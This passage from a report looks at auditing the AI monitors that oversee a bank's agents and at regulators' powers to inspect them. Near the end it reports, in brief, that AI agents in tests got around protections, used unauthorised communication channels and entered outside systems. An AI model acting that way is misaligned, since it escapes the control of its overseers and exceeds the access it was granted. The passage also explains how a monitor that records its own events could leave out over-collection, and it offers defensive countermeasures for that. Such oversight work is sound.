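When the researchers randomly removed half of the data labels, rather than a tenth as before, the monitor missed 60% of the bank agent's erasure violations and 53% of its consent violations. It still caught every purpose violation, because the purpose rule uses a separate label. Adding wrong labels at a rate of 10% caused false alarms in up to 16% of a shopping agent's harmless conversations, but in none of the bank agent's. Applying the rules typically takes about two millionths of a second per event, so checking the bank's 500,000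 daily steps would take about a second once the steps were labeled.

### Turning these systems on the monitor

Neither group tested its system on a monitor, but the one built by Kahani and colleagues could probably be adapted. The bank would treat the monitor as one more agent and record an event each time it reads a field, sends an alert or opens a file for a reviewer. The policy might look like this:

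| The monitor's purpose | Data it may use |
|---|---|
| Check that the sanctions search came first | Tool names, order and times |
| Look for hidden instructions | Text of uploaded documents |
| Let a reviewer settle an alert | The flagged run |
| Measure missed cases | A random sample of cleared runs |

The minimisation rule would then catch a monitor that read a payslip just to check the order of steps. Labelling data would be easier for a monitor than for an agent in conversation, because the monitor reads from known fields. But a label such as "document text" wouldn't show that one payslip also mentioned union dues.

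None of the four rules covers storage limitation, so the auditor would have to add one. This is fairly simple because the formal logic can express time limits. The new rule would state that if the bank creates a record at time t, the log must show the destruction of its key by t + 30 days. This would catch records that the deletion software skipped, but not a copy that never appeared in the log.

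AudAgent is less suitable for checking a provider's monitor. It can check only what leaves the customer's computer and what comes back, and its designers assume that providers use the data only as the agent's software intends. The bank could instead use a similar tool to look for personal data in the alerts its own monitor sends out. AudAgent missed between a quarter and a half of personal details in tests, so limiting alerts to a fixed list of signals would be safer than writing them in free text.

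With either system, the result depends on who records the events. If the monitor's own code records them, a monitor that collects too much could leave those events out, and the checking software would find no violations. The storage system that supplies the data should record them instead, using attested software and a log whose root the bank sends out every day. The auditor could then check the rules using only the labels, without reading anyone's payslip. The monitor could hide what it had read only if the storage system failed too.

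## Who can inspect monitors today, and what have inspections shown?

Data protection authorities in the EU and the UK can already demand to see a monitor's code and the records it keeps. The European Commission can test general-purpose AI models, and private auditors can see what a law or contract allows. But the results that the UK, Irish and Canadian authorities published in 2026 are mainly about the data companies use to train models. The ICO's unfinished enquiries into the summer's agent incidents come closest to an inspection of monitoring.

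### Who can demand what

Article 58 of the GDPR gives data protection authorities the widest powers. They can audit a company, order it to supply any information they need, see all the personal data involved, and enter its premises to examine the equipment. An authority could demand the monitor's source code if it needed the code to find out why the monitor reads payslips, although the article doesn't mention source code. The authority could then fine the bank and order it to delete records or switch off the monitor.

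The ICO has similar powers under UK law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also lets it summon people for interviews and make a company pay for a report by an approved expert. Such reports could help it inspect monitors, since few regulators employ people who can judge how a probe works.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It normally starts by asking for documents. If those aren't enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can test the model, ask for source code and appoint outside experts. The Commission would examine a monitor only as one way a provider controls its model's risks. It might ask how many attacks the monitor misses, but would leave it to a data protection authority to ask why the monitor still stores personal data such as an applicant's passport scan.

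In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against unfair or deceptive business practices, which would include promising zero data retention and then keeping the text. It can demand documents, written answers and testimony. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies to explain how they monitor companion chatbots for harm and what they do with personal information from the conversations. The orders cover both monitoring and privacy, but the companies write the answers themselves. The FTC also has no authority over banks, so it could question the provider about the bank's traces but could not question the bank itself.

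| Inspector | Can it see the monitor's code? | Can it see stored records? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection authority | Yes, if it needs to | Yes, including personal data | Deals only with data protection |
| European Commission, for general-purpose models | It can ask for the model's code; the monitor's is less certain | Mainly documents about the model and its risks | Covers the provider, not the bank |
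| FTC | It can demand it in an investigation | It can demand them in an investigation | No authority over banks |
| Private auditor | Depends on the law or contract | Often only a sample | The audited company usually pays |
| Evaluator embedded in an AI company | If the company agrees | If the company agrees | The company can end the arrangement |

### Private auditors and voluntary promises

Some American laws assign inspections to private auditors. California's privacy regulations, which took effect in January 2026, require yearly cybersecurity audits of companies whose handling of personal data poses a significant security risk, with the first reports due in 2028. The auditor must examine access controls, logs and deletion schedules, and can't rely mainly on managers' assurances. Such an audit could cover the conversations that a provider's monitor stores, but the state's privacy agency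 normally receives only a certificate that the audit took place.

Illinois's 2026 law on frontier developers also gives private auditors a role, but it is about safety. An auditor who compares a developer's conduct with its safety plan can check how long the developer keeps records only if the plan covers that. Six US House members from both parties have proposed independent security audits for the most powerful models, according to LBC's *UK data watchdog monitors rogue AI agents after multiple hacking incidents*. The Department of Commerce would accredit the auditors.

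Audits can miss serious problems. A 2012 settlement with the FTC required Facebook to have an outside assessor review its privacy programme every two years. The accounting firm PwC found Facebook's privacy controls effective for the two years to February 2017. But during that period, in 2015, Facebook learned that an app developer had passed users' data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica.

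AI companies have also made voluntary promises. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match this. Later that month, both companies and four others signed a legally unenforceable White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

These promises could give outsiders earlier access to real records. The researchers who investigated the July attack on Hugging Face read about 1,300 transcripts, but only after the attack. An evaluator already working inside the company could measure what its monitors miss before anything goes wrong, and could publish the error rates that customers lack. But the promises are about safety, so an evaluator might never check whether a monitor reads more than it needs.

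### Most supervision has been about training data

In October 2026, the ICO reported on a two-year programme that examined the makers of foundation models, the general-purpose models that other companies build on. It chose 11 developers by their UK market share, how likely they were to break the law, and whether they used riskier training data. Ten have made or promised changes: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. The ICO paused its work with the eleventh, xAI, after opening a formal investigation into xAI's Grok.

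Many developers knew too little about whether their training data contained personal data, according to National Law Review's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Compliance of Generative AI Foundation Model*. Some also lacked evidence that they needed the data, or hadn't explained whether they could use something less intrusive, such as synthetic data. TLT's *ICO Secures Data Protection Improvements From Leading AI Developers* (2026) adds that the ICO wants evidence that safeguards work, and that "improving AI products" is unlikely to be a specific enough reason for using personal data.

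A provider that had to justify its monitor would presumably need the same kind of evidence, such as a comparison of longer and shorter retention windows. No provider has yet published such a comparison.

The report also affects monitors that companies have trained on real traces. Hunton's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Challenges in AI* explains that the ICO thinks a model can fall under data protection law if someone could use it to extract personal data from its training set or to single out a person. An inspector who checked only the bank's stored payslips might therefore miss personal data in the monitor itself.

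Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) supervises many of the same companies because they have their European headquarters in Ireland. Its report on 2021–2025 covers about 180 AI products and services, according to Legal 500's *The Data Protection Commission's 2026 AI Insight Report* (2026). The DPC made recommendations on 59% of the AI launches it dealt with in 2024 and 2025. It typically made three per product, and 72% of all its recommendations concerned transparency.

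The DPC delayed 5% of launches. This could mean that early talks solve most problems in time, which is the DPC's view, or that it rarely insists on a solution before launch. The figures alone don't show which is true, but the DPC has stepped in when it thought the risk was high. In 2024, it asked Meta to pause a plan to train on users' data, and Meta returned in 2025 with more filtering and clearer notices. It also went to court over the use of personal data to train Grok, and the company behind X agreed to stop using the data and delete the datasets.

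In Canada, the federal privacy commissioner and the privacy authorities of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta jointly investigated OpenAI. They concluded that the company had collected too much personal information to train GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and had done so without valid consent. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), over 99% of the initial training data came from publicly accessible sources, such as forums and social media.

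### What the regulators looked at

In the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), the Canadian investigators relied mainly on written statements from OpenAI's lawyers, interviews with several employees (some at its San Francisco headquarters), and their own tests of ChatGPT as ordinary users between November 2023 and May 2024. They also had the results of OpenAI's tests of its safeguards. The list of evidence doesn't include OpenAI's source code or a sample of stored conversations.

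Supervision by the DPC is usually voluntary. Companies give it some access to a product, answer questions and supply their risk assessments. As Legal 500 points out, the DPC doesn't approve products or declare that they comply with the GDPR, so a provider can't reassure the bank by saying that the DPC has looked at its monitor.

Regulators can still learn a lot by trying out a product. In January 2025, DPC staff checking a live chatbot found that non-subscribers using it on phones couldn't opt out of having their data used for training. The fault may have affected about 7.7 million people. The company fixed it by February and promised not to train on data it had collected in the meantime.

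A similar fault in the bank's monitor would be much harder to find this way. Applicants never see the monitor, so an inspector posing as an applicant would have no setting to test. The inspector would need inside access or planted test applicants.

Since 2023, the DPC has also asked companies for reports on how their language models and safeguards perform in practice. Companies must compare the results with their original risk assessments and fix what doesn't work. Regulators could use the same method for monitors by asking for the number of false alerts, the share of test attacks each monitor missed, and the age of the oldest record it used.

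### Has anyone examined safety monitoring?

| Inspection | Retention | Safety monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| ICO report on ten developers | Not among the five areas TLT lists | Not among them either |
| ICO enquiries about agents | No findings yet | Risk assessments and safeguards during tests; no findings yet |
| DPC report | Not the subject of the case studies in Legal 500's summary | Companies reported on how safeguards performed |
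| Canadian investigation | Yes, for data used to develop and deploy GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Not among the seven issues investigated |

The five areas TLT lists are legitimate interests, sensitive data, transparency, access requests and objections. All could apply to a monitor, but the ICO was examining how companies develop models.

The clearest finding on retention comes from Canada. OpenAI released the two models before it finalised a formal policy on keeping and deleting personal information. It kept data from public websites for "as long as necessary to train successive iterations" of its models, which sets no real limit. OpenAI has since committed to a formal retention policy, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI violated Canadian privacy laws, federal and provincial watchdogs say*.

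Engadget's *Canadian officials claim OpenAI violated federal and provincial privacy laws* reports that OpenAI also agreed to confirm within six months that it has protected retired training datasets from use in active development. This seems to let OpenAI keep some old data if it protects them from such use. A regulator might allow the same for a monitor's records during an investigation, but would find it harder to accept for a bank's payslips once nobody needs them.

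The investigation also didn't cover business customers' use of OpenAI's models through its programming interface, which is how the bank's agents would use them. It therefore doesn't show whether Canadian regulators would accept keeping traces for 30 days.

The ICO's enquiries may produce a more useful answer. In August, it said only that it was watching the hacking incidents closely. By October, it had questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. It asked several developers and their testing partners what risk assessments and safeguards they had when agents reportedly got around protections, used unauthorised communication channels and entered outside systems.

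Those questions are relevant to monitoring because OpenAI had left its monitors for misaligned behaviour off during such tests. If the ICO treated this as a failure to protect personal data, companies would have a real example of when too little monitoring breaks the law. But the enquiries may reveal much less about how long a monitor can keep customers' data, since security tests involve few customers.

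### Less data or better evidence?

OpenAI has faced pressure in Canada over both reporting users to police and deleting data. In February 2026, a gunman killed several people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had flagged and banned the alleged shooter's account in 2025 but hadn't told the police. After the shooting, officials demanded changes, and OpenAI agreed to work more closely with Canadian police and health agencies. Three months later, the privacy authorities criticised the company for having released its models without a final deletion policy.

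These demands conflict mainly over conversations that nobody flagged and that turn out to matter months later. When an account has been flagged, a company can delete old training data and still keep the account's messages, along with the reasons its staff gave for not calling the police. The victims' families are suing OpenAI, and those records will probably matter in court.

Inspectors also take much longer to act than most deletion schedules allow. The ICO announced its enquiries about agents almost three months after the attack on Hugging Face. Under a strict 30-day limit, records of the attack would have been deleted about eight weeks earlier. The Canadian investigation took three years, and OpenAI had retired the models before the authorities published their findings. If the bank kept every trace for three years in case of an inspection, it would hold the details of about 11 million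 applicants.

A random sample would expose far fewer people. Suppose the bank deletes most traces after 30 days but keeps 100 runs a day, chosen by software, for 183 days. That adds 15,300 runs, or about 5%, to the 300,000 it already holds. An inspector who arrived four months later could still read 300 runs from any three-day period, enough for a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects 1% of runs. To justify the sample, the bank could cite the GDPR's requirement that companies be able to demonstrate compliance, though it should black out names and sensitive details that the inspector won't need.

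Any given run would have only a 1% chance of being in the sample, so after a single serious incident the bank would still have to suspend deletion before the run involved was deleted. Regulators could make this more likely by sending a short preservation request as soon as they hear of an incident and asking detailed questions later. The request should name the runs or dates it covers, because otherwise the bank might suspend all deletion.

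### How regulators coordinate

In the UK, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the ICO and the regulators for competition, communications and financial services. It can't make binding decisions, so if the financial regulator wanted the bank to keep its traces and the ICO wanted them deleted, the forum could help the two agree but couldn't overrule either.

The DRCF's members do work together on AI. *Harnessing Innovation and Growth Opportunities from AI Foundation Models* (Almond and Hayter, 2025) sets out a joint view from the ICO and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). The CMA has since helped the ICO write advice for people who use agents. DRCF members are talking to companies that launch agents in the UK and, according to Malcolm, have written to ministers to urge companies to approach regulators before a launch.

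The ICO's guidance on agents, due in spring 2027, could settle part of the conflict over records. TLT notes that the ICO's call for evidence included a question about how organisations track what their agents do, so the ICO should have some practical examples. The bank would benefit most from a list of what a log must contain to reconstruct a decision and how long the bank may keep each item. If the guidance says only that logs must be detailed enough but no more detailed than necessary, the bank will still have to guess what to record and how long to keep it.

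Besides the guidance, the plan that the ICO (2026) sent to the government in May includes a code of practice on AI. The code will be statutory, so courts will have to take it into account where it is relevant.

The EU has a stronger arrangement within data protection. The authority in the country where a company has its main EU base leads the case, other affected authorities can object to its draft decision, and the EDPB can settle the dispute with a binding ruling. The duty to cooperate is weaker between regulators in different fields of law. In the *Meta* case, the Court of Justice held that a competition authority examining a company's GDPR compliance must cooperate with data protection authorities and can't contradict their decisions. *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report* (Linkomies) describes the DPC's preparations for new duties under the AI Act, so in Ireland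 one regulator may be able to weigh both sides itself.

Authorities that investigate together can still reach different conclusions. The four Canadian authorities shared staff and evidence and published one report, but the federal commissioner considers the case conditionally resolved, while British Columbia and Alberta consider it unresolved. Quebec considers it unresolved on consent and conditionally resolved on several other points. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder* adds that Quebec made its own recommendations on retention. The authorities apply different laws, and the provincial ones can order changes, while the federal commissioner can only recommend them.

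### Inspecting traces without taking them away

An auditor can't read a trace without handling personal data, but doesn't need to take a copy. At the bank, an inspection could work like this:

1. The auditor picks runs at random from the bank's log.
2. The bank shows her the traces on its own computers, in a session that blocks downloads. Software hides names and account numbers.
3. If she needs a hidden detail, for example to check that an agent opened the account for the right person, she asks to see it. The system records her request and the reason.
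4. She leaves with run codes, a hash of each trace and her findings, which name no applicants.
5. The bank preserves the traces that seem to break a rule and deletes the others on schedule.

Suppose the auditor reads 299 traces and finds problems in seven. The bank keeps only those seven, which cover about 21 people, for longer than usual, and she keeps none. If the bank later disputes her findings, the hashes will show whether anyone has changed the seven traces.

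The bank controls the computers in this arrangement, so she should check each trace against the bank's log in case someone has doctored it. A regulator that takes the bank to court may also need real copies as evidence, but it could ask for only the seven traces and not the other 292.

If the bank's auditor used AI agents to read the traces, as the July investigators did, and the model ran on another company's servers, she would inadvertently give that company the applicants' data too. She should instead send her software to the bank, which would run it on the traces and return only totals, such as the number of runs in which the monitor opened a payslip unnecessarily. Attestation could show her that the bank ran her version of the software.

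Data protection authorities can demand full copies, and their staff have a legal duty of confidentiality. The authorities could still use the same method for routine inspections, because anyone who stole full copies from a regulator would get the same passports and payslips.
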